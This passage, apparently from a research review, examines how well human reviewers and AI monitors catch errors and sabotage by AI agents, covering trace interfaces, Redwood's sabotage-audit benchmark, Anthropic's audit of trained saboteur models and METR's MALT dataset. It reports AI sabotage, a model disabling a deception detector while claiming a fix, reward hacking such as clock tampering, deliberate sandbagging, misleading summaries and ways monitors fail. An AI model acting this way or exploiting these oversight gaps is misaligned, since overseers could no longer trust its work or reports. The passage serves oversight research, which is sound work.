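For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of these designs in a new interface, which kept the full trace and added highlights, links to the websites the agent had visited, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

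Twelve new participants judged four runs with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and most of the wrong ones showed few signs of it. For example, the agent named only one of the three Apple board members who fitted a description, and gave the saving on passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art as $195 instead of $265. Participants could use the web freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, and participants took a little under four minutes on average.

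Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The researchers call this no meaningful improvement, and the confidence interval for the effect ranges from a moderate decline to a large gain. The published percentages also don't show that the whole gain came from runs where the agent's answer was right, which is more discouraging because it means people got no better at spotting wrong answers.

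People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a count that can be worked out from the reported results. Twelve people judged four runs each, making 48 judgements per interface, half on right answers and half on wrong ones. Accuracy was 72.92% with the ordinary trace and 77.08% with the new interface, which means 13 and 11 mistakes. With the ordinary trace, the confidence ratings for rejected right answers had a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits exactly two ratings, a 1 and a 2. So two of the 13 mistakes were rejections of right answers, and the other 11 were acceptances of wrong ones. With the new interface, nobody rejected a right answer, so all 11 mistakes were acceptances of wrong ones. The average confidence ratings for accepted wrong answers, 3.64 and 4.82, are consistent with this count, since 11 whole-number ratings totalling 40 and 53 would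 give those averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (derived) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The hit rate was therefore 54% with both interfaces, and the false alarm rate fell from 8% to zero. With only 24 wrong answers per interface, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, and the uncertainty is even greater because each person made several judgements. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the new interface.

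The new interface seemed to save some time. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, though this difference could also be due to chance.

### False confidence

People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the new interface. The effect is large by the usual standards, though its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

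The bottom two rows of the table show that, with the ordinary trace, people who accepted a right answer were on average 1.4 points more confident than people who accepted a wrong one. Rechecking the approvals they felt unsure about would therefore have turned up a disproportionate share of the errors. With the new interface, confidence was slightly higher for the wrong answers. If that pattern is real, the new interface removed a useful warning without helping people catch more errors.

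Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks. They had made the displays by hand to imitate what an automated system might produce, and they based the check marks on the agent's own account. If the trace recorded that the agent had met a requirement, they gave it a check mark even when the agent hadn't met it. One participant complained that the marks seemed "100% confident" and left no room for doubt.

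Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, a reviewer could have confirmed every multiplication and still been wrong about the youth price.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked at whether other kinds of explanation are safer. They gave people hard mathematics and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups of 25 people saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

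People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With the model's full reasoning, they accepted 76% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. With an argument in favour of the answer, they accepted 75% and 58%. The figures for wrong answers are derived from the published precision and recall. Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That seems fair for the one-sided argument but overstated for the reasoning, which mostly helped people recognise right answers. However, the reasoning didn't help people reject wrong answers, as a safeguard needs to do.

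People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. This was the only kind of explanation that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but a drop of six percentage points in groups this small may well be chance. Showing both sides is a promising idea for trace displays, which tend to list the reasons to believe an answer and leave the reviewer to think of objections.

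### Passing checks and silent defects

A separate study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), found the same combination of missed errors and high confidence among people working with a coding agent. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with the agent. Two of the tasks contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked.

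Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Hardly any of this was due to people not bothering to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. But in 23 of them they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they investigated a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those investigations produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, participants had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

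One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. Checking worked when the participant had a specific idea of what might be wrong, and agents' traces generally aren't designed to provide one.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and repairing a defect itself takes time, so this difference doesn't show that participants would have resolved the rest if they had looked for five more minutes.

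Feedback may have helped participants fix more silent defects. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could account for some of that, but one participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap. Participants' average confidence barely changed. Outside the study, few people who review an agent's work are told what they missed.

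### What a summary leaves out

People often read even less than these participants did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers, most of whom worked at the same technology company, relied on summaries and spot checks instead of reading full traces. The tasks they delegated were fairly small, which made the work easier to review afterwards.

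Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries, the final messages in thousands of real coding sessions, with the logs of what the agent had done. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the final message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even when it only had to count actions by broad type, such as reading a file or running a command.

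Summaries of sessions that later needed human correction were just as sparse as the rest, so a reader couldn't use the amount of detail to decide whether to look further. This is more worrying than the omissions themselves, since any summary has to leave things out and readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened.

The further the agent departed from its original plan, the more the summary also resembled that plan compared with what the agent did. This comparison is crude because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used six broad types of action. But a user who approves a plan and later checks the summary against it may find the closest match when the agent has strayed furthest from the plan.

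### Four ways to oversee an agent while it works

Reviewing a finished run comes too late to prevent some harm from actions such as a payment or a public post. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people who supervised an agent while it worked on live websites, under four oversight strategies. The strategies, some of which were built around a plan, differed in how they divided the work between the user and the agent and in how closely they kept the user involved.

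The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies. The improvement in people's success at stopping the problematic actions they could see was weaker and less reliable.

The distinction is easy to miss if a study reports only how much harm got through. Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions in 100 runs and the user corrects 30% of them, leaving 14. If working from a plan halves the number of problematic actions and the user still corrects 30%, only seven get through. Oversight has become twice as effective by one measure, yet the user is no better at spotting trouble. (The numbers are made up to illustrate the point.)

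Reviewing a plan is still worthwhile because it lets the user settle an ambiguity before the agent settles it badly. People do engage with plans, and Claude Code users reject 39% of them. In the aquarium task, a plan that stated the assumption of non-resident prices might have saved several participants from a wrong answer. But a plan can't include problems that come up only when the agent reaches the website, such as a missing youth price, and approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

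Chen and colleagues' interviews and observations suggest that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment called for a decision. Having the controls wasn't enough, and neither was keeping people more involved throughout. No single strategy scored best on all of the participants' ratings.

### From wrong answers to misaligned actions

The errors in all these studies were either honest mistakes or planted by the researchers, so the hit rates don't apply directly to misaligned agents. Some misaligned actions would be easier to catch than a bad estimate of a child's ticket. Most people would presumably notice an unexpected charge on their credit card, just as most participants in Yan's study blocked the public post about travel plans.

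In other respects the studies made detection easier than it would be in practice. Participants knew their job was to judge the work, and at least half of the finished answers that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed them were wrong. They also had a browser, and in the third study many redid the task themselves. That goes beyond a quick look, yet they still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

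The agents are also out of date. The second study used runs by GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so reviewers would see more correct work between errors and may become less watchful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. This is consistent with a single success being enough to put people at ease, but the evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

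The displays rely on the agent's account, which is a more serious problem if the agent is misaligned. A check mark copied from the trace was unreliable even when the agent had only made a mistake. A misaligned agent's account may be misleading for other reasons too, so the reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the contents of the shopping cart or the website's own records.

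People in these experiments also judged whether the answer was correct, and a misaligned action may not affect the answer. An agent might correctly calculate the saving on the aquarium passes and also buy them without being asked. A list of requirements for the answer wouldn't necessarily show the purchase. A flowchart might, so the design that did worst at exposing wrong answers could do better at exposing unrequested actions. None of the three studies included a run that would test this.

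A display meant to catch misaligned actions would have to show the agent's important decisions, including those that did not affect the answer. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors can identify important decisions. In one test, which uses 100 real coding sessions, the monitor sees each session up to the point where the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and has to identify that decision and the evidence for it. Sun and colleagues also built a tool that sorts the trajectory into linked groups of requests, actions and responses. It improved results for most of the eight models, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the test's three measures. A person who relied on a monitor's list of decisions would often be looking at the wrong ones, and might feel more confident because of the list if it has the same effect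 as the new interface in the third study.

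## Two hours per case: auditing research code with AI help

In two hours, a reviewer can read and run the code behind a result instead of relying on a summary. Auditing Sabotage Bench, a 2026 test by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave people roughly two hours to decide whether research code contained sabotage. Such sabotage is worrying because AI companies increasingly use agents for safety research, and a sabotaged experiment could lead them to trust a dangerous model.

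The benchmark's builders describe it in the post *Research sabotage in ML codebases*. It uses nine codebases from existing machine-learning papers. For each codebase, one of the builders prepared an honest version that reproduced a key finding and one or two sabotaged versions that produced a qualitatively different finding. Each auditor received the paper and one version of the code, which had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

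The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports 31 human auditors. They spent 15 minutes with the paper and then 105 minutes with the code. They could run experiments and take breaks while these ran. They also received a finished audit by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and relied heavily on AI models to understand the code. At the end they rated the chance of sabotage from 0 to 100% and listed five possible fixes in order of preference.

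### Suspicion and repair

| | People with AI help | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Right fix ranked first | 38% | 42% |
| Right fix among the top five | 54% | 53% |

The AUC measures suspicion. It is the chance that a random sabotaged codebase gets a higher rating than a random honest one, so an auditor can score well without knowing what is wrong with the code. The fix rates cover only the sabotaged codebases and measure whether the auditor located the damage. In 46% of those codebases, none of the five changes a person proposed was the right one.

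An auditor can also find the damage without suspecting sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6, another of the AI auditors, rated most codebases less than 50% likely to be sabotaged, even when it proposed the correct fix, because it tended to see odd choices as reasonable. Such an audit is good enough for a scientist who only wants a sound experiment, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to let the same agent work on the next one.

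If the ratings of honest and sabotaged codebases follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 means that their averages are about 0.66 standard deviations apart (AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is that distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). A threshold halfway between the averages would then flag 63% of the sabotaged codebases and 37% of the honest ones. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 5% of the honest ones, people would catch about 16% of the sabotaged codebases and Gemini about 27%.

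These scores are also very uncertain. If each of the 31 people audited one case, the published percentages fit 13 sabotaged cases, with the right fix ranked first in five and in the top five in seven. On that assumption, the human AUC has a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.88. That range includes both the score expected from guessing and Gemini's score, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the model was better than the people. The interval for ranking the right fix first is also wide, from about 18% to 64%.

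More auditors would narrow these ranges but wouldn't make nine codebases representative of research in general. The benchmark's builders call it small and easy to overfit to. One person made all the sabotaged versions that the human auditors saw, so the scores may partly reflect that person's habits.

### Honest code that looks suspicious

Ordinary research code is full of bugs, strange patterns and questionable decisions. These made auditors more suspicious of honest codebases and took up places on their lists of fixes. Most of the ratings from people, from Gemini and from GPT-5.2 were above 50%, although each case was as likely to be honest as sabotaged.

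Suppose the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, is ten times higher in the code than in the paper. An auditor who spots this has found a real discrepancy. Whether it matters depends on how sensitive the result is to the learning rate, and the surest way to find out is to rerun the experiment.

Without such a test, an auditor can raise the hit rate just by reporting everything odd. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers found planted flaws in statistical work almost every time but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. The best models in a study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, however, found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and code.

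False alarms are much rarer when the question is narrow. In *ReproBridge* (2026), a project to make machine-learning papers easier to reproduce, two AI auditors judged whether attempts at specific tasks from papers had produced a valid result. Pairs of people checked 818 of the outcomes by hand. Each AI auditor had wrongly flagged only 4 of the 779 valid ones, but one had missed 8 of the 39 invalid ones and the other had missed 15. Whether a particular number came from a genuine run has a fairly definite answer, whereas an auditor asked to find any sabotage in a codebase has to decide what counts as suspicious and when to stop looking.

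### Different people, different scales

Another problem with the human AUC is that people used the suspicion scale differently. One person might have answered 60% when they saw nothing unusual for research code, and another when they were almost certain of sabotage.

In an invented example, a suspicious auditor rates an honest codebase 60% and a sabotaged one 80%, while a trusting auditor rates an honest one 20% and a sabotaged one 50%. Each auditor ranks their own two cases correctly. But when their ratings are pooled, one of the four sabotaged-honest pairs is in the wrong order, because the trusting auditor's sabotaged case (50%) ranks below the suspicious auditor's honest case (60%). The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75 instead of 1.

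Each AI model used the scale more consistently, so this problem affected it less. Part of the gap between 0.68 and 0.77 may therefore come from how the scale was used rather than from a difference in skill. The fix rates also suggest this, since they don't depend on the scale and were nearly identical for people and Gemini.

A lab could reduce the problem by having every auditor first rate some practice cases with known answers, or by having several people rate each codebase. It would still have to choose a threshold for action. In a comment under the post, one of the builders says Gemini flagged basically everything it saw and often gave ratings above 90% or below 20%, even after being told to be less extreme. It still had the best AUC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. Anyone who took a 90% rating from such an auditor at face value would accuse a lot of honest researchers.

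### Strange or deliberate

According to the same comment, the hard part was often deciding whether suspicious things were intentional or honest mistakes, not finding them. Opus and many of the people got confused by the number of design choices in each project, while some others were very overconfident after a shallow look.

Two hours with the code gives an auditor little evidence of whether a flaw is deliberate, because a sabotaged line can be identical to a careless one. Evidence about how the line got there would distinguish them, but the auditors had only the paper and the finished code. A trajectory might help if it showed that the agent had tested the correct setting and then discarded it. It might also mislead, as Anthropic found when it revised its first reading of the security incidents.

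The experimenters knew which versions they had sabotaged, but a company that audits an agent's real work may never learn whether its auditors' accusations were right. The newsletter summarises a test in which the UK AI Security Institute ran four Claude models on 270 research scenarios. An AI grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm. None of the models had sabotaged anything unprompted, although they often recognised such scenarios as tests, so they could behave differently in real work.

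### How much of the human score was human?

The auditors started with GPT-5.2's audit and consulted AI models throughout, so 0.68 isn't the score of people working alone. Because the post reports no unaided group and no separate score for GPT-5.2, we can't tell whether people improved on the audit they received, copied it, or made it worse. GPT-5.2 was itself too suspicious, and reading its list of problems first could have caused some of the people's excess suspicion.

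The people thought they had something to add, and some said the models were weaker at research taste and at judging whether a design decision was good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), a larger study of scientific peer review, gives this some support. In that study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported 60% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, often because they didn't know the conventions of a subfield or exaggerated minor issues.

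Kim and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, while two human reviewers overlapped on only 3%. A second person is therefore more likely than a second model to notice something new, if the person reads the code before seeing the model's assessment. The auditors in Redwood's experiment already had the model's assessment, which would tend to draw their attention to the same places.

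The comparison is also somewhat unfair to people because all nine papers were public. The models may have seen them in training and remembered the true findings, which would make an altered result easier to spot. According to the newsletter, this likely inflated the scores. On the other hand, the builders saw models get substantially better at finding some of the flaws during the project, and developers have since replaced all three tested models. A repeat would probably produce a higher AI score, and perhaps a higher human score too, since the people would have better AI help.

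The builders also had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini produce sabotaged versions. On Claude's, the stronger set, the best AI auditor reached an AUC of 0.80 and ranked the right fix first in 68% of cases, compared with 42% on the versions made by a person. So it located Claude's sabotage more often, but found it about as hard to tell from honest code. All the reported audits of these AI-made versions were by AI models.

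### Does more time help?

Experts who review medical research without AI have done no better in about the same time. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers, each with nine major errors they had inserted, to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to figures from the trial reported in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), a review of experiments on peer review.

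In *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), human annotators had no time limit. They averaged 103 minutes per agent transcript and reached an AUC of 0.65, lower than the best AI monitors of the time.

Working with an agent for hours is no substitute for reviewing its work. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers each worked with a coding agent on one task for around five hours, and 94% did not detect its sabotage. Their feedback suggests that they reviewed little of the code and trusted the agent too much. They may have spent less time checking than Redwood's auditors did. A safety monitor warned some of the developers, but 56% of that group still accepted the malicious code.

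Even looking at code for longer may not mean reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The researchers didn't count how many faults participants found, so looking for longer may have had a benefit they didn't measure.

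None of these studies gave similar people different amounts of time with the same material, so they don't show how much an extra hour helps. The 38% here can't be compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, or with the 54% of wrong answers that people rejected in about four minutes, because the tasks are too different. Sabotaged research is probably much harder to recognise than a command that wipes a database.

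More time would presumably help someone who used it to run decisive tests. Redwood's auditors said two hours wasn't a lot, and a full rerun of a machine-learning experiment can take longer. Adding a specialist reviewer may also help. In the *BMJ* trial, short training courses made little difference to how many errors people found, but Bruce and colleagues report that adding a specialist statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript in two trials, both at the same Spanish medical journal.

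### The cost of two hours

Auditing 1,000 codebases for two hours each would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. If 10 of them contained sabotage, auditors using the halfway threshold from the bell-curve calculation would flag about six of those 10 and 367 honest codebases. Someone would then have to spend more than two hours on each of those 373.

Labs are moving in the opposite direction. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and found that code output was rising while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a person can read code carefully and have nothing to say, but they also quote an OpenAI researcher as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

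They propose spending the limited hours on auditing a sample. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, without AI help, as in an oral examination. If nobody could explain the work, development that depended on it would stop until somebody could. Even a modest sample could reveal that a team has lost track of what its agents are doing, because the problem would be widespread.

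Sampling is much less useful against a single act of sabotage. If a lab audited one codebase in ten and its auditors ranked the right fix first in 38% of the sabotaged ones, they would correctly identify the damage in about 4% of all sabotaged codebases. Choosing which codebases get a two-hour audit would therefore matter more than making the auditors modestly better, and the lab would have to choose based on a quicker, less reliable look at all the codebases.

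## People and AI reviewers together: a blind audit and a labelled set of transcripts

An AI model could take that quicker look and pass the suspicious cases to a person. Anthropic does something similar before it releases a new Claude model. An AI auditing agent puts the model through hundreds of invented situations, and a researcher reviews the results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this process would detect a model trying to sabotage Anthropic.

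The researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. One was trained on examples of blatant damage, and the other two on examples of subtler sabotage. One of those two was also trained on invented documents about a Claude that had turned against Anthropic. The researchers call all three saboteurs overt because they didn't train any of them to hide from an audit. The two remaining models were harmless. One was the version the saboteurs started from, and the other had further training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

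The saboteurs did most of their damage in work for Anthropic and behaved more or less normally elsewhere, so a few ordinary test questions probably wouldn't have exposed them.

### Two hours for five models

Starting from about 700 different instructions, the auditing agent tested the models by acting out situations with them, producing about 2,100 transcripts. It scored and summarised each transcript, then produced an overall report and average scores for each model. It could also read the models' private reasoning, or write the first words of a model's reply to see how the model would continue.

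Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Bowman does a similar job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. Bowman judged all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Two hours for five models is 24 minutes each, much less than Redwood's auditors spent on a single codebase. It is also about 3.4 seconds per transcript, so Bowman can't have read more than a small share of them. Bowman opened the ones the agent had scored highest for concerning behaviour. One of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour that nothing in the situation had prompted, a category that doesn't mention sabotage.

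These transcripts contained several examples of open sabotage by each of the three saboteurs, mostly in coding tasks. In one, an engineer asked the model to repair a safety program that kept running out of memory. The program scanned AI outputs for signs of deception and similar problems. The model disabled the detection and told the engineer that the program was fixed.

In another, an employee demanded that the model release an AI system outside the company without authorisation. The model rightly refused, but it wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would have approved it.

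One of the harmless models also gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for more clear sabotage by that model, found none, and kept the estimate below 50%. In a real audit, Anthropic would have followed up on red flags like this one.

### What the agent missed on its own

Of the three saboteurs, only the one trained on blatant damage stood out from the harmless models in the agent's overall reports and average scores.

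Yet the agent's scores and summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. The overall reports left those transcripts out, and the averages hid them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 420 transcripts with a typical score of 2 out of 10, and that four of them show open sabotage and score 10. The average rises from 2 to 2.08, too small a change to notice. Sorting the transcripts by score puts all four at the top of the list.

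Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit still needs a person. This evidence supports that conclusion, though part of what Bowman did was simple enough to automate. An agent told to report its ten most alarming transcripts might have identified the same models. Someone would still have had to judge whether those transcripts showed sabotage or just erratic behaviour, which the harmless models also produced.

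The score of one out of three is also partly due to the harmless models used for comparison. All five models misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released to the public. If the harmless models had behaved as well as that version, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

### Judging a model instead of a run

Bowman had to judge a model, and one damning transcript was enough to do that. The users and reviewers in the earlier experiments had to judge a single command, answer or codebase.

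The difference matters most when a model misbehaves rarely. On one set of ordinary users' coding sessions, the two subtler saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of their responses. If a model misbehaves openly in 1% of its runs, a person who reads one random run has a 1% chance of seeing it, while 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one case (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). The auditing agent could produce as many runs as it needed and choose situations likely to prompt sabotage, whereas a user checking last night's work has only that one run to read.

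Reading many transcripts also gives better evidence of motive. A single disabled safety check could be a clumsy repair, but it is much harder to explain as a mistake when the same model also damages other projects and writes that it intends to.

Still, Bowman probably spent only minutes on any one transcript. So a quick look can work if a monitor has picked out the right transcript and the model did not try to hide what it did. The human reviewers in the earlier experiments mostly had neither advantage.

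### What three out of three is worth

Five models are too few to establish how reliable the audit is. A process that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear two out of two a quarter of the time. The explicit evidence in the transcripts makes a lucky guess unlikely, but we can't infer from it how another auditor would do with other models. Bowman is also an expert who knew that the exercise might include saboteurs, whereas real auditors usually expect the model to be fine.

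The saboteurs were easy targets in other ways. Their misbehaviour spread to some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see it. Some of their confessions may be a side effect of how the researchers trained them. When the agent supplied an opening such as "The next time I'm deployed," one model continued with a plan to sabotage the company, and a model that acquired its goals in a more natural way might not do that. (Bowman didn't come across this example during the exercise and got the verdict right without it.)

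A model that only did slightly worse work than it could, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch. No single transcript would prove anything, so the auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

A model might also detect that it was being audited and behave well until the audit ended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same problem for the fixed tests the company uses alongside monitoring and adversarial audits.

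The audit is therefore best read as a basic check, which Anthropic's process passed. A failure would have been alarming because it would have meant that the company could miss a model that did not try to hide.

### 10,919 labelled transcripts

Developers who want to measure a monitor more precisely need many more cases, each with a reliable label. In October 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on software and research tasks.

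MALT mainly covers two kinds of behaviour that can spoil a test of an AI model. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a training script faster but instead submitted the original, untrained model as its result. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could, and METR counts sabotaging the task as sandbagging.

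| Runs in MALT | Number | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that arose naturally | 171 | Human review |
| Misbehaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | METR's instructions, plus human review |
| Harmless, reviewed | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No sign of misbehaviour, no human review |

The natural cases include 103 reward hacks and 32 cases in which an agent gave up on a task with plenty of resources left. METR found them by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a model to help sort transcripts. People then reviewed each one. The cases aren't very diverse, and at least 44 of the reward hacks came from one OpenAI model, o3.

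METR also searched its existing runs for clear sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model sabotaged the task in 445 of the resulting runs and refused to in 419. In the rest, it solved only part of the problem, imitated a weaker model, or reasoned about whether to try hard. Because the model often mentioned its instructions, METR used another Claude model to edit those mentions out of the reasoning. Staff spot-checked a hundred edited runs and found no mistakes.

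MALT tests monitors on natural cheating and on artificial sabotage. Nearly all the sandbagging comes from one model that was told to sandbag, and METR says these examples are often obvious.

### How reliable the labels are

METR presumed that all the unreviewed runs were harmless, but it estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, which would be about 490 runs. Each wrong label means some misbehaviour went unrecorded, so the unreviewed runs could contain nearly three times as many natural cases as the 171 that people confirmed, though many would presumably be mild. METR sensibly leaves the unreviewed runs out when it scores monitors.

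METR doesn't report how often two of its reviewers agreed, but TRACE, a similar collection of coding runs, has such a figure. According to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently judged whether each run was realistic and contained a reward hack. They accepted about 81% of the runs and rejected more in categories that call for subjective judgement.

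Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82. Kappa corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. If they agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *e* by chance alone, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). When chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.82 means they agree on 91% of cases.

That agreement is high, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, since two engineers who both miss the same trick still agree. The engineers were also looking for reward hacks in transcripts generated to contain them, which is much easier than finding one in a week of ordinary work.

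Some researchers then use a model to extend the human labels to more data, which adds more error. The labels in *MisTrace*, a dataset of agent runs, come from an AI judge calibrated against human labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the judge's F1 score against the human labels is 0.784. F1 combines the share of hacking that the judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. If the two shares were equal here, the judge would have missed more than a fifth of what people labelled as hacking, and more than a fifth of its flags would have been wrong. A detector that matched this judge perfectly would make the same errors.

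### How well monitors do on MALT

The best monitor that METR tried, GPT-5, reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff can check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, a company with a million harmless runs would have 50,000 false alarms to check.

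Seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors detect sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. A reward hack is usually visible in the code, but when an agent gives a wrong answer on purpose, its reasoning may be the only evidence of its intention. METR warns that some sandbagging is probably impossible to detect from a transcript. Monitors did about as well when METR rewrote the reasoning to be vaguer, shorter or partly in another language.

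Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, the agent tampered with the clock that the scoring program used, to make its code appear a thousand times faster, and called this a "performance trick" in a comment. A monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gave the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also found a few obvious reward hacks that its monitors hadn't flagged.

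METR put little effort into improving its monitors, and better models have come out since. But a newer test suggests that MALT is still hard, at least for inexpensive models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking data from several public sources and tested six such models as detectors. The best had an AUC of 0.962 across all cases, but only about one case in twelve came from MALT. The four strongest models that covered every source had hit rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources, and overall accuracy 11 to 16 points lower.

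MALT and TRACE consist of long runs in which an agent uses tools, so they are closer to what a monitor would face in practice than the other material, much of which is shorter. Quan and colleagues point out that the sources also differ in their tasks, labels and kinds of hacking, so length and tool use may not be the whole explanation. They left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words), a limit that a long coding session can easily exceed.

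### Scoring monitors against people who miss things

All these hit rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people in the earlier experiments missed a large share of the harm they were shown. If the dataset's labellers did the same, the published figures would be wrong in both directions.

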